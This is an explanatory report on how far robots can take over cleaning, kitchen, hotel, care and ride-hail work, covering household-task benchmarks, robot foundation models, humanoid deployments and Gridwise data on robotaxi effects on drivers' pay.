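Janitors, hotel cleaners, cooks, waiters and care aides hold about 12.3 million jobs in the United States. Most of their work is handling things, so a camera can't take it over the way it can take over much of a night guard's work. An employer doesn't need a permit for a robot that makes beds or chops onions, and the robot's cost depends largely on how fast it works and how often a person has to step in. For these jobs, capability therefore matters more than cost or permission.

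### Why hands are harder than wheels

Clearing a hotel breakfast table is harder for a robot than crossing the lobby, because the robot has to handle dozens of different objects rather than avoid them. A plate keeps its shape, but a napkin crumples, and a half-full glass spills if the arm moves too fast. Some cups stand behind teapots, so the robot has to move one object to reach another. The arrangement also changes with each group of guests.

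People manage this largely by touch. According to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026), a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and can move in roughly two dozen independent ways. Some robot hands match it on one measure, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Cameras can partly make up for this. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Benjie Holson says he learned that Physical Intelligence's robots had inserted keys and spread peanut butter without any force sensing. Cameras help less when the robot's hand blocks the view of the object, or when the robot is handling a person's arm.

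Small error rates also compound over a task with many steps. If clearing and resetting a table takes 20 steps, a robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 82 percent of tables without a mistake (0.99^20). At 95 percent per step, it finishes only about 36 percent. To finish 99 tables in 100, it has to get 99.95 percent of steps right.

Recovering from mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If the robot fumbles 5 percent of steps but notices and corrects four out of five fumbles, only 1 percent of steps fail, and it again finishes 82 percent of tables. It can recover from dropping a fork, but not from breaking a glass or burning a sauce.

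### Six household tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots for Epoch AI on household, industrial and navigation tasks. They placed each task on one of five levels of readiness:

1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.
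4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or in a limited way.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

None of the six household tasks got past "validated in lab".

| Task | Level | What robots had done | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts (95% success) and harder items such as jeans (75%) | About 5 times slower than a person on simple items, at least 10 on jeans |
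| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try | Slow, in videos sped up as much as 10 times |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces, but never did the whole job | From 40% slower to more than 4 times slower |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, but never took one out of an indoor bin or closed it | About 10 times slower |
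| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured water, with spills | Up to 2 times slower |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Made a sandwich and an omelette, but no pasta or salad | 2.5 times slower for the sandwich |

Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, meaning whether a robot can handle tasks and settings it wasn't trained for. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developer has trained for one task in one setting, and they caution against assuming it would work elsewhere. They consider speed a lesser obstacle, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles thousands of different products in warehouses at close to human speed, but Amazon arranged the storage around the robot and keeps people out of the area. A hotel can't arrange its guests' belongings to suit a robot.

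A robot can do well at one laundry task without being able to transfer much of its skill to others. DYNA Robotics had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4 percent success and no human help. The company put its speed at about 60 percent of a person's. But 850 napkins in a day is about one every 100 seconds, so at that ratio a person would take about a minute per napkin. Unless the fold was elaborate, the robot worked at less than 60 percent of a person's speed.

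DYNA's paid work at a commercial laundry is better evidence. Its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. If a person needs 20 seconds per towel, folding that many would take about 1,100 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs over the three months. But the towels were simple and uniform, so these results are weak evidence of how well the robot would fold a family's laundry.

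Robots score much lower on broader tests. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that robots succeeded at 89 percent of tasks on a controlled simulation benchmark but fully completed only about 12 percent of realistic household activities.

### How robot foundation models learn

The leading developers of household robots all use foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The most common design, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and produces the movements of the robot's arms.

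Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a large dataset, which may include images and text from the internet, recordings of many different robots, video of people at work, or simulations. In fine-tuning, people repeatedly teleoperate the robot through the task, and the model learns to imitate them. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026).

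Different robot skills call for different training data. Simulation works well for balance, because the floor behaves predictably. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the California company Figure, describes a control system that learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. A second network uses images from cameras in the robot's head and palms, and signals from touch sensors in its fingertips, to control every joint. Figure also collects video of people doing things in their homes, which is much cheaper per hour than teleoperating a robot.

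Pretraining helps mainly by reducing the data a developer needs for each new task. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with specialist models, each trained on a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Pretraining can also help a robot work in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalising to new homes as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity. The paper's model, trained on data from about 104 homes, did nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in those homes.

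But the robots remained slow and unreliable. On Holson's manipulation tasks, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. The company's most recent model has a memory of at most about 15 minutes, whereas a housekeeper has to remember which rooms still need towels.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest published advance since Epoch AI's review came on September 17, 2026. Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had humanoid robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials (56 percent), according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

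华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a robot passed the tidying test only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety even once. The robots had practised the three tasks elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to them.

Figure also tested a model with the same design and practice data but without pretraining on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour. It succeeded in only 9 percent of trials. Because the models differed only in this pretraining, the comparison isolates what the human data added. Index is growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock.

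The jump from 9 to 56 percent looks smaller when measured per toy. If the robots' success at tidying matched the overall average and each toy was an independent step, their success rate per toy rose from about 84 to 96 percent, a fourfold reduction in errors. To tidy 99 rooms in 100, they would have to reduce errors per toy by a further factor of nearly 60, which is almost three more fourfold reductions.

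Figure chose the tasks, ran the test itself and left out some of the hardest parts of a cleaner's job. To make a bed, a robot had to put the pillows and the corners of the quilt in the top third of the bed and leave it flat, but it didn't have to strip the bed or fit clean sheets, as a hotel cleaner does. Training a robot in a hotel's own nearly identical rooms evidently wouldn't be enough to make it reliable. Figure's previous model, which had trained on data from the place where it worked, succeeded only about as often as Helix 2.5 did in unfamiliar homes.

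Other developers have reduced the practice a robot needs. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild AI each announced a model that can learn a new task from a single human demonstration. Skild said its model can learn tasks up to ten minutes long. If this works outside the companies' own demos, a restaurant could teach a robot a new dish without hiring an engineer.

### Language models at the controls

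General AI models such as Claude can already plan a meal or write a cleaning schedule. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, tested whether they could also control a robot. Several language models attempted simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by sending movement commands to a robot arm. The best model completed 5.5 percent of the tasks, and several completed none.

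The language models did much better when they supervised a robot model (a vision-language-action model), which proposed each movement for them to accept, change or replace. But on tasks familiar to the robot model, every one of them did worse than the robot model alone, because they overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that the robot model could not do at all, the strongest language models had some success. The language models seem most useful for spotting that something has gone wrong.

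Controlling legs was even harder, and no model ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Controlling the joints directly would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed fewer than one every two seconds, so the simulation had to be paused while the models computed their commands. Stronger language models have come out since, so these results are a lower limit on what is possible now.

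AI could lower the cost of installing a robot in a small hotel well before it improves the robot's grip. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes to complete four tasks that involved connecting to a robot dog's sensors and writing control programs for it. A team of non-experts with an older version of Claude had needed three hours for the same tasks, and a team without AI had needed six. Opus 4.7 still failed to make the dog nudge a beach ball back to its starting point.

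### Humanoids in paid work

Robot makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70 percent went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The remaining 30 percent, about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work.

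TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a different count. It puts the total at 19,100, with more than 70 percent, or about 13,400 robots, in industrial and commercial uses. The definitions probably differ, since a robot that a company hires for an exhibition is in commercial use but doesn't do a worker's job. Either number is tiny compared with 12.3 million workers. Chinese companies made at least 95 percent of the robots, so the US import ban probably keeps most of them from American employers.

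| Robot | Use by late 2026 | Price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (Agility) | Moves boxes in warehouses and factories | Under $8,500 a month | Works in an enclosure, away from people |
| Figure 02 and 03 | An 11-month job at a BMW plant, then home tests | About $130,000 for the 03 | 56% success in unfamiliar homes |
| Optimus (Tesla) | Production has just begun | Not announced | No sales to other companies until about the end of 2027 |
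| NEO (1X) | Deliveries to US homes planned for late 2026 | $20,000, or $499 a month | Needs remote operators |
| G1 (Unitree) | Mostly research and education | $13,500 | Overheats |

Digit has the longest record of paid work. It has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at one warehouse in Georgia. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98 percent accuracy, so something went wrong with about 500 of them. That error rate may be tolerable for plastic boxes, but not for plates of hot food. Digit costs $8,500 a month, so to break even it would have to replace about 370 hours of a $23-an-hour janitor's work each month, or about 12 hours a day.

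Agility's bookings come from one unnamed customer, which has ordered 1,000 robots over three years on condition that Agility meets certain milestones, according to GeekWire. The company has reported only $1.8 million in revenue (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Its filing includes an illustrative plan for about 800 robots in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030, according to Dynamo, a venture capital firm. Even 7,000 robots would equal only 0.3 percent of the number of janitors in the country, and Agility builds its robots for warehouses.

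Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina, or about 400 per working day, before Figure retired them. Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla would need at least a year to reach production of 20,000 robots a week. That is nearly as many each week as the whole industry shipped in six months, so the target is too ambitious to use for planning.

Unitree is one of the two largest makers of humanoid robots by volume. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that it shipped more than 7,000 robots in those six months. Its G1 is cheap and athletic, but one industry analyst said in July that it could work for only 5 to 15 minutes before needing 10 minutes to cool down. It would therefore spend 40 to 67 percent of a shift resting, which makes its cost per hour of work much higher than its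 price suggests.

These paid jobs are all in factories and warehouses rather than hotels, restaurants or care homes, and in each one the robot repeats a single task in one area.

### Home robots with remote operators

1X, a Norwegian-American company, plans to put its humanoid, NEO, into homes before its software can do the chores. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that remote operators will control NEO at first, which raises privacy concerns because they can see into the customer's home. 1X hopes to collect data from these homes and automate more of the work over time.

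The new hands on 1X's NEO robot can sense a grape slipping and shift from pinching it to supporting it from below. But 钟 (2026), citing *Wired*, reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had programmed some of the movements in 1X's videos in advance or controlled them remotely. The robot's battery lasts about four hours.

The $499 monthly subscription limits how much help the robot can get from human operators. At $25 an hour, it pays for 20 hours of an operator's time, or less than five hours a week, with nothing left over for the robot itself. At $2.50 an hour, it pays for 200 hours a month. 1X therefore has to automate most of the work, hire operators in low-wage countries, or lose money on every customer who uses the robot much.

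When a family replaces its cleaner with a rented robot that someone operates remotely, the job moves to the operator, much as Kiwibot used remote drivers in Colombia. The cleaner still loses the work, and this could happen much sooner than full automation because the operator supplies the judgement that the software lacks.

Teleoperation also makes demonstrations hard to interpret. Tesla's robots served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently with people controlling them. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but says many unusual situations required teleoperation. Companies rarely publish how much of the time people control their robots, so buyers usually can't tell how much labour the robots save.

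### Whether progress will speed up

Those who expect rapid progress point to language models, which improved steadily as developers added data and computing power. Figure found a similar pattern as it added human recordings, and it has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training. Robot models also have plenty of room to grow, since Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* finds that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1 percent of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields.

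This also suggests that computing power hasn't been the main constraint. Language models could learn from a large share of everything people have written, but nobody had a comparable record of people handling things. The case for rapid progress therefore depends on whether video and other recordings of people can provide one. Figure's comparison is the best evidence so far that they can, at least for three chores.

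Newman is sceptical partly because the public can't test these robots and has to rely on videos, where companies can choose to show only their successes. Figure's test answers some of this criticism, since it counted every trial in homes the robots had never entered, but it doesn't address Newman's point about context. In a nursing home, a robot would have to tell how much help each resident needs, and whether a hitch in their step is normal or a sign that they are about to fall.

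The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects progress to take much longer. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of his rule, a robot needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and work 99.9 percent of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine, such as 99.99 percent. By that rule, robots that first folded shirts convincingly around 2024 would reach 99.9 percent reliability in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Self-driving cars fit the pattern fairly well, since companies gave impressive demonstrations in the mid-2010s and still serve only some cities.

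Predictions from both sides look doubtful. Rintamaki predicted in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90 percent general reliability by the end of 2026. The results from Figure's homes make that very unlikely. But DYNA's robots reached 99 percent on towels far sooner than Brooks's rule would suggest. The rule seems too pessimistic for one repetitive task, but more plausible for a robot that must do everything a housekeeper does.

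Sceptics' lists of unsolved tasks can also go out of date quickly. Around the start of September, Understanding AI noted that nobody had announced a solution to any of the harder tasks Holson set in January, including making a bed. Within weeks, Figure's robots were making beds in strangers' homes, though their work may not have met Holson's standard.

### Machines built for one task

Purpose-built robots have spread further than general-purpose ones because they avoid most of the work of handling objects. A self-driving floor scrubber is an ordinary scrubbing machine with sensors and navigation software. A worker typically drives it around the shop once, and it then repeats the route by itself. In 2019, Walmart announced plans to add 1,500 of these scrubbers. Workers still fill and empty the tanks and clean the edges, corners and washrooms.

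If a scrubber costs $15,000 a year to own and maintain, it breaks even by saving about 650 hours of a janitor's time, or less than two hours a night. Retailers usually say the machines free staff for other work. That may be true, but a shop that hires a cleaning contractor can also buy fewer hours, and the cut wouldn't appear on its own payroll.

Serving robots are wheeled shelves that carry dishes between the kitchen and the tables. By the end of 2022, the Japanese restaurant group Skylark had about 3,000 of them. Waiters there walk less, but they still deal with customers and load most of the dishes onto the robot. In the United States, Chili's stopped expanding its trial in 2022, after it had reached about 60 restaurants.

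Tipping may explain part of the difference. US federal law lets restaurants pay waiters as little as $2.13 an hour if tips bring them up to the minimum wage. At that rate, a robot that rents for $1,000 a month costs more than the cash wages of two full-time waiters. In Japan, where customers don't tip, the restaurant pays the whole wage, so it saves the whole wage when a robot replaces a waiter. Serving robots should therefore make more sense in California, which requires the full minimum wage before tips, than in Texas.

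Hotel delivery robots carry towels and toothbrushes to guests' rooms, using the lifts by themselves and phoning the room on arrival. They save a night clerk from leaving the front desk, but each trip replaces only a few minutes of work. Hospitals use similar robots to carry supplies. The Henn na Hotel in Japan went much further, opening in 2015 with robots at reception and in the rooms. By 2019, it had removed more than half of its 243 robots because they made extra work for the staff.

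Kitchens have produced some of the clearest evidence of labour savings. Flippy, a robot arm made by Miso Robotics, lowers and lifts baskets of chips, and White Castle announced in 2022 that it would put the arm in 100 restaurants. At the American salad chain Sweetgreen, a conveyor carries bowls under machines that dispense the ingredients, while people still wash and chop the ingredients and finish the bowls. The company reported that labour costs as a share of sales were about 7 percentage points lower at its first automated restaurants than at comparable ones. Labour costs are a little under 30 percent of its sales, so this is a cut of about a quarter. New restaurants that open with fewer staff don't dismiss anyone, so the effect is mainly that fewer jobs are created.

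Robots have not brought care homes large savings or large job losses. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) used regional differences in robot subsidies to isolate the effect of robots on Japanese nursing homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots mostly helped with lifting or monitored residents, so they made the aides' work easier without replacing it. But the anthropologist James Wright found that staff at one Japanese home soon stopped using a lifting machine because wheeling it from room to room took too long.

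### Five indoor jobs compared

The same robot would find these jobs very different, mainly because of the surroundings, the objects and the people.

| Job | How structured the place is | How varied the objects are | How much contact with people matters | Work most open to robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors | Open floors are regular, washrooms and desks less so | Moderately | Little, especially at night | Scrubbing and vacuuming floors |
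| Hotel cleaners | Rooms are alike, but guests' belongings lie anywhere | Very, with a lot of soft fabric | Little | Folding laundry, carrying linen |
| Kitchen workers | Fixed workstations, often cramped and hot | Moderately in a chain, very in a restaurant with a changing menu | Little with customers | Frying, dispensing, simple assembly |
| Waiters | Crowded, with chairs and people in the way | Moderately | A great deal | Carrying dishes |
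| Care aides | A different home for each client, or a busy ward | Very, including people's bodies | It is most of the job | Fetching supplies, watching at night |

Janitors are likely to lose hours before kitchen, hotel and care workers, because much of their work is cleaning open floors in empty buildings, and machines that do this are already on sale. They spend the rest of their hours cleaning washrooms, emptying bins and wiping up spills, which a robot would need hands to do.

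Robots will probably replace workers at large restaurant chains next. In *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Asplund reports Xia's view that food preparation mostly happens at fixed stations, where a robot arm without legs can do the work for less. Xia sells robot arms, but his argument is sound. A chain can also redesign its menu and kitchen around a machine and use the design in hundreds of restaurants, which an independent restaurant with a new menu every week can't do.

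Hotel rooms vary less than homes, but robots can't easily make up for their slowness there. If a housekeeper makes a bed in five minutes, a robot that is five times slower needs 25, and it can't catch up overnight because guests are asleep in the beds. At Figure's 56 percent success rate, a person would also have to inspect every bed and redo about six of every 14. Hotels are more likely to start using robots in the laundry room, where towels are uniform and the work can continue all night.

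Waiters' jobs are protected more by their work at the table than by the difficulty of carrying plates. A restaurant can do without most of its waiters, and without robots, if customers order on their phones and collect their own food. Full-service restaurants have less reason to automate table service because their customers pay for attention as well as the meal.

Home care combines the conditions that are hardest for robots. Aides work in a different home for each client, with clothes, food and medicines in different places, and they handle people who may be frail, confused or frightened. Even if a robot could dress a cooperative person successfully 99 times in 100, it would fail about three or four times a year when dressing that person once a day, and one of those failures could cause a broken hip.

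## Measuring whether workers have lost work or pay

Ride-hail drivers are the first service workers whose displacement by robots might be measurable. Thousands of robotaxis compete with them in a few cities, and many drivers use apps that record every trip and its pay. Hotels, care homes and guard companies use too few robots for an effect to show up in pay or employment figures. Even for drivers, the evidence so far is mixed, and no published figure isolates the effect of robotaxis.

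### Losses without layoffs

Uber and Lyft don't employ their drivers, so when there is less work, drivers get fewer offers instead of being laid off. Some accept lower earnings, others work longer hours to make up the difference, and some eventually stop using the app.

People who never start driving can also lose potential work. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in June that the company was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, where its app offers Waymo's cars. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that this was partly to protect existing drivers' earnings. According to The Rideshare Guy, an Uber spokesperson gave a different reason, saying the company was spending less on driver marketing in some cities because more drivers were joining on their own.

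Suppose a city has 10,000 drivers and 4,000 of them quit each year. If only 3,500 people replace them, the city has 5 percent fewer drivers a year later, although nobody has lost a job. The remaining drivers may be busier and earn more per hour. A study of their hourly pay would show a gain, even if robotaxis had taken work that 500 other people would have done.

Hourly pay can also recover by itself. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2017), in *Labor Market Equilibration*, found that when Uber raised fares in US cities, drivers' hourly earnings rose but fell back within about two months, as drivers worked more hours and spent more of them waiting. If robotaxis reduced hourly pay, it could recover because some drivers would leave and the rest would get more trips. Researchers therefore need to know how many people drive and for how long, as well as what they earn per hour.

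### What Gridwise found

Most of the public data come from Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their earnings. It has published three comparisons of cities with and without robotaxis, using records that by early 2026 covered more than 800 million trips.

The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* compares July 2025 with July 2024 and reports that hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities but rose slightly nationwide. Utilisation, here the share of a driver's time online spent with a passenger, fell by 8.6 percent in Los Angeles but rose a little in Austin and Phoenix.

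For the second analysis, Gridwise Analytics (2026) added Atlanta and compared the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024. Drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.32 percent fewer trips per hour, while trips per hour fell 2.56 percent nationwide. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives the changes in hourly pay for the three cities where it fell.

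Gridwise's latest edition, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2024, and its results look much better for drivers. The platforms' share of the fare fell in all five cities but rose elsewhere.

| Place | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, late 2024 to late 2025 | Platform's share of the fare, spring 2024 to spring 2026 |
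|---|---:|---:|---:|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | No fall | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | Not included | No fall | −28.7% |
| Comparison figure | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

In San Francisco, the median fare was $16.95 in both periods, but the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. If drivers received the whole $1.46 difference, their pay per trip would rise by at least a tenth. San Francisco drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter, though some of that may have come from working more hours.

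Platforms also changed how they top up drivers' pay. Across the five cities, what Gridwise calls incentives fell from 41 to 18 cents per trip, while bonuses rose from 50 cents to $1.43. Together they rose from 91 cents to $1.61, so measuring incentives alone would wrongly suggest that top-up pay fell by more than half.

San Francisco drivers' hourly pay was 7.9 percentage points behind the national trend in the first study and 3.5 points behind in the second, even though Waymo quadrupled its trips in 2025. These results therefore don't show a steady decline in drivers' pay as robotaxis spread. Platforms may have narrowed the gap by taking smaller fees to keep enough drivers on the road and compete with Waymo. If so, robotaxis helped drivers for a while, but platforms could raise their fees again once they need fewer drivers.

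### What the 2.76 points measure

The simplest way to estimate the effect of robotaxis is to subtract the national change from the change in the robotaxi cities:

**−5.32 − (−2.56) = −2.76 percentage points**

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. For a driver who would otherwise complete 80 trips a week, the difference is about two fewer trips. It measures the effect of robotaxis only if trips per hour would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without them, and if Gridwise measured similar drivers in both years.

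Trips per hour can fall because drivers wait longer between passengers or because each trip takes longer. If robotaxis were simply taking passengers, longer waits should explain most of the fall. But Quartz reports that utilisation fell by 2.5 percent in the robotaxi cities and 2.1 percent nationwide, a gap of only 0.4 points. Most of the 2.76-point gap in trips per hour must therefore come from longer trips. These figures imply that the average trip took about 3 percent longer in the robotaxi cities (0.975 ÷ 0.9468) and 0.5 percent longer nationwide.

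Robotaxis could still be the cause, if they took the short downtown trips and left the long ones to human drivers. Gridwise also found that pay per trip rose in most of these cities, which would fit that explanation. Worse traffic would also make trips longer. Either way, a driver who makes fewer but longer trips doesn't necessarily earn less.

The study also lacks a baseline without robotaxis for San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in late 2024. For those cities, it can only compare a period with fewer robotaxis to one with more. Service began during the year only in Austin and Atlanta, the two cities where hourly pay did not fall.

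Five cities is a very small sample, and Los Angeles, where trips per hour fell by nearly 10 percent, has a large influence on the result. If Gridwise weighted the cities equally, the average fall in the other four was about 4.2 percent, and leaving out Los Angeles shrinks the gap from 2.76 percentage points to about 1.6.

A comparison with San Francisco also suggests that robotaxis were not the main cause of the large fall in Los Angeles. Hourly pay fell more than twice as much in Los Angeles, even though Waymo has fewer cars there than in the San Francisco area and they serve a much bigger population. Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026) estimates that each robotaxi in Los Angeles also made about half as many trips a day. Weak tourism and film production are plausible causes of the larger fall that year.

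An increase in the number of drivers could produce the same gap. If drivers' total hours online grow by 5 percent and trips by 2 percent, trips per hour fall by 2.9 percent even with no robotaxis. This would bias the comparison only if driver hours grew faster relative to trips in the robotaxi cities than elsewhere, and Gridwise's published figures cannot rule that out.

Uber also says in its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that it used savings on insurance to lower fares, and that Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the markets where they fell most. Trips there then grew faster than in the rest of the country. Lower fares can therefore hide the loss of some passengers to robotaxis by keeping drivers busy. But insurance is unlikely to explain why San Francisco's fee rate fell by 46 percent and Los Angeles's by only 3 percent, since both cities are under the same state law.

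Pay rules can also hide a loss. California guarantees app drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for time spent on trips, so the guarantee doesn't replace what drivers lose when they wait longer between passengers. Their pay per hour on trips can hold steady while their total pay falls. In February 2024, Lyft also began promising drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay, starting in its major markets. That could raise drivers' pay in those cities for reasons unrelated to robotaxis.

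The drivers in the sample may also differ from drivers in general, because people who install an app to track their earnings probably drive more than casual drivers do. If casual drivers quit first, Gridwise's data would miss many of the departures. The mix of users may also change from year to year, so it would be better to follow the same drivers throughout.

If the national figure includes the five robotaxi cities, Gridwise is partly comparing those cities with themselves, which would make the effect look too small. If they supplied a fifth of the national data, for example, trips per hour in the rest of the country would have fallen by only 1.87 percent, and the true gap would be 3.45 percentage points.

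Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors, so the 2.76 points are a good reason to investigate further but don't measure displacement.

### What Uber and Lyft report

Uber reported in February 2026 that it had more human drivers in Austin and Atlanta than a year earlier, and that they earned more per hour on average. The reported pay increase seems to contradict the first Gridwise study, in which Austin's hourly pay fell by 5.3 percent, but it fits the second. Quartz notes that hourly base pay fell in Austin in late 2025 but total hourly pay did not, so bonuses and other extras probably made up the difference.

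Uber didn't say how large the increase was. US consumer prices were rising by nearly 3 percent a year, so drivers who earned 1 percent more per hour would have been worse off.

Uber's evidence on passengers is more informative. The company compared trips inside the robotaxi zones of Austin and Atlanta with trips in its 20 largest US cities, and trip growth in the zones accelerated after the robotaxis arrived. More people tried Uber for the first time, and existing customers rode more often. This suggests that some robotaxi trips were new business, although Uber may also have promoted the service heavily there.

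*CEO David Risher's annual letter to shareholders* (Risher, 2026) reports that Lyft's rides with human drivers also grew, by almost 10 percent in the San Francisco region, faster than in comparable cities, while robotaxis added millions of rides in a single quarter. Uber's trips there were growing faster than in the rest of the country too, so the growth can't come only from one company taking customers from the other.

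But the number of rides doesn't measure drivers' pay. If rides grew by 10 percent and the number of drivers by 15 percent, the average driver would have about 4 percent fewer rides. Growth in rides doesn't rule out displacement either. Suppose human drivers gave 100 rides last year and 110 this year, while robotaxis gave 25 this year. If a fifth of the robotaxi passengers would otherwise have ridden with a human driver, drivers gained ten rides but would have gained 15 without robotaxis.

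Official data for San Francisco are also encouraging, but they exclude ride-hail drivers, who are contractors rather than employees, and end before most of Waymo's growth. *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025), an article in The Economist, reports that employment at the city's taxi and limousine firms grew by 7 percent in 2024 and total pay by 14 percent, or about 6.5 percent per worker.

Uber and Lyft want investors to believe that robotaxis will enlarge their market, and Uber also wants cities to require a mix of robotaxis and human drivers. Their figures are still useful, because the companies have complete trip records and would be taking a legal risk if they misled investors. But outsiders can't check which cities, months and measures the companies chose to leave out.

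### What drivers report

Drivers describe much larger losses than Gridwise found. Some in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen 30 to 40 percent in a year, and nearly all of them said the turning point was the arrival of Waymo, which had only about 100 cars there at the time.

Both could be right. Gridwise measured average hourly pay across the city, and a driver who depends on short trips downtown might lose far more than average. A driver who also cut their hours because the work had become less worthwhile would lose even more. But drivers who have lost a lot are also the most likely to speak up, so we can't tell from their accounts how common such losses are.

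The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo launched there in June 2025. Axios reports that the union's evidence consists of anecdotes and screenshots of earnings in a WhatsApp group. Liza Ramsey of the union acknowledged that it has no combined data and that the cost of petrol, insurance and maintenance could also be contributing.

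Some of the most striking claims measure losses from too early a date. One Atlanta driver told WSB-TV (2026) that his income was down 40 percent since 2020, but Waymo gave no rides in the city for most of that time. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* describes losses over a single year, a more relevant period, though the drivers blamed the apps' pay algorithms as well as robotaxis. The same driver seems to appear in both reports, so they are not independent evidence.

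Fuel alone could account for a noticeable loss. The Rideshare Guy reported in June that petrol had risen by almost 40 percent since the start of the Iran war. A driver who covers 20 miles an hour in a car that gets 25 miles to the gallon uses 0.8 gallons an hour. If petrol went from $3 to $4.20 a gallon, that driver would pay an extra 96 cents an hour, or about 4 percent of gross hourly earnings of $25. Drivers would notice this loss, but Gridwise's pay figures would not show it because they are before expenses.

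In Los Angeles, drivers' complaints have more support from data. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites a Gridwise analysis showing that drivers there have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Displacement could explain this, but so could a weak local economy. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the losses were concentrated in the neighbourhoods and hours in which Waymo was busiest.

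### Exits in Wuhan

Drivers in China made similar complaints earlier. The Wuhan taxi company that asked the authorities to limit robotaxis in 2024 said that four of its 159 taxis (2.5 percent) had stopped running since April because incomes had fallen. If robotaxis were the cause, this is an example of displacement that shows up as taxis leaving service.

Robotaxis may not have caused the hardship among Wuhan's taxi drivers. Baidu had several hundred robotaxis in the city, where tens of thousands of taxis and ride-hail cars were already competing for passengers. Chinese cities had attracted so many new ride-hail drivers that several local governments were warning people not to join them. But Baidu was charging very low fares, so its robotaxis could have affected prices more than a fleet of that size normally would. The taxi company's complaint is therefore evidence that its drivers were struggling,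 but it provides little evidence of the cause.

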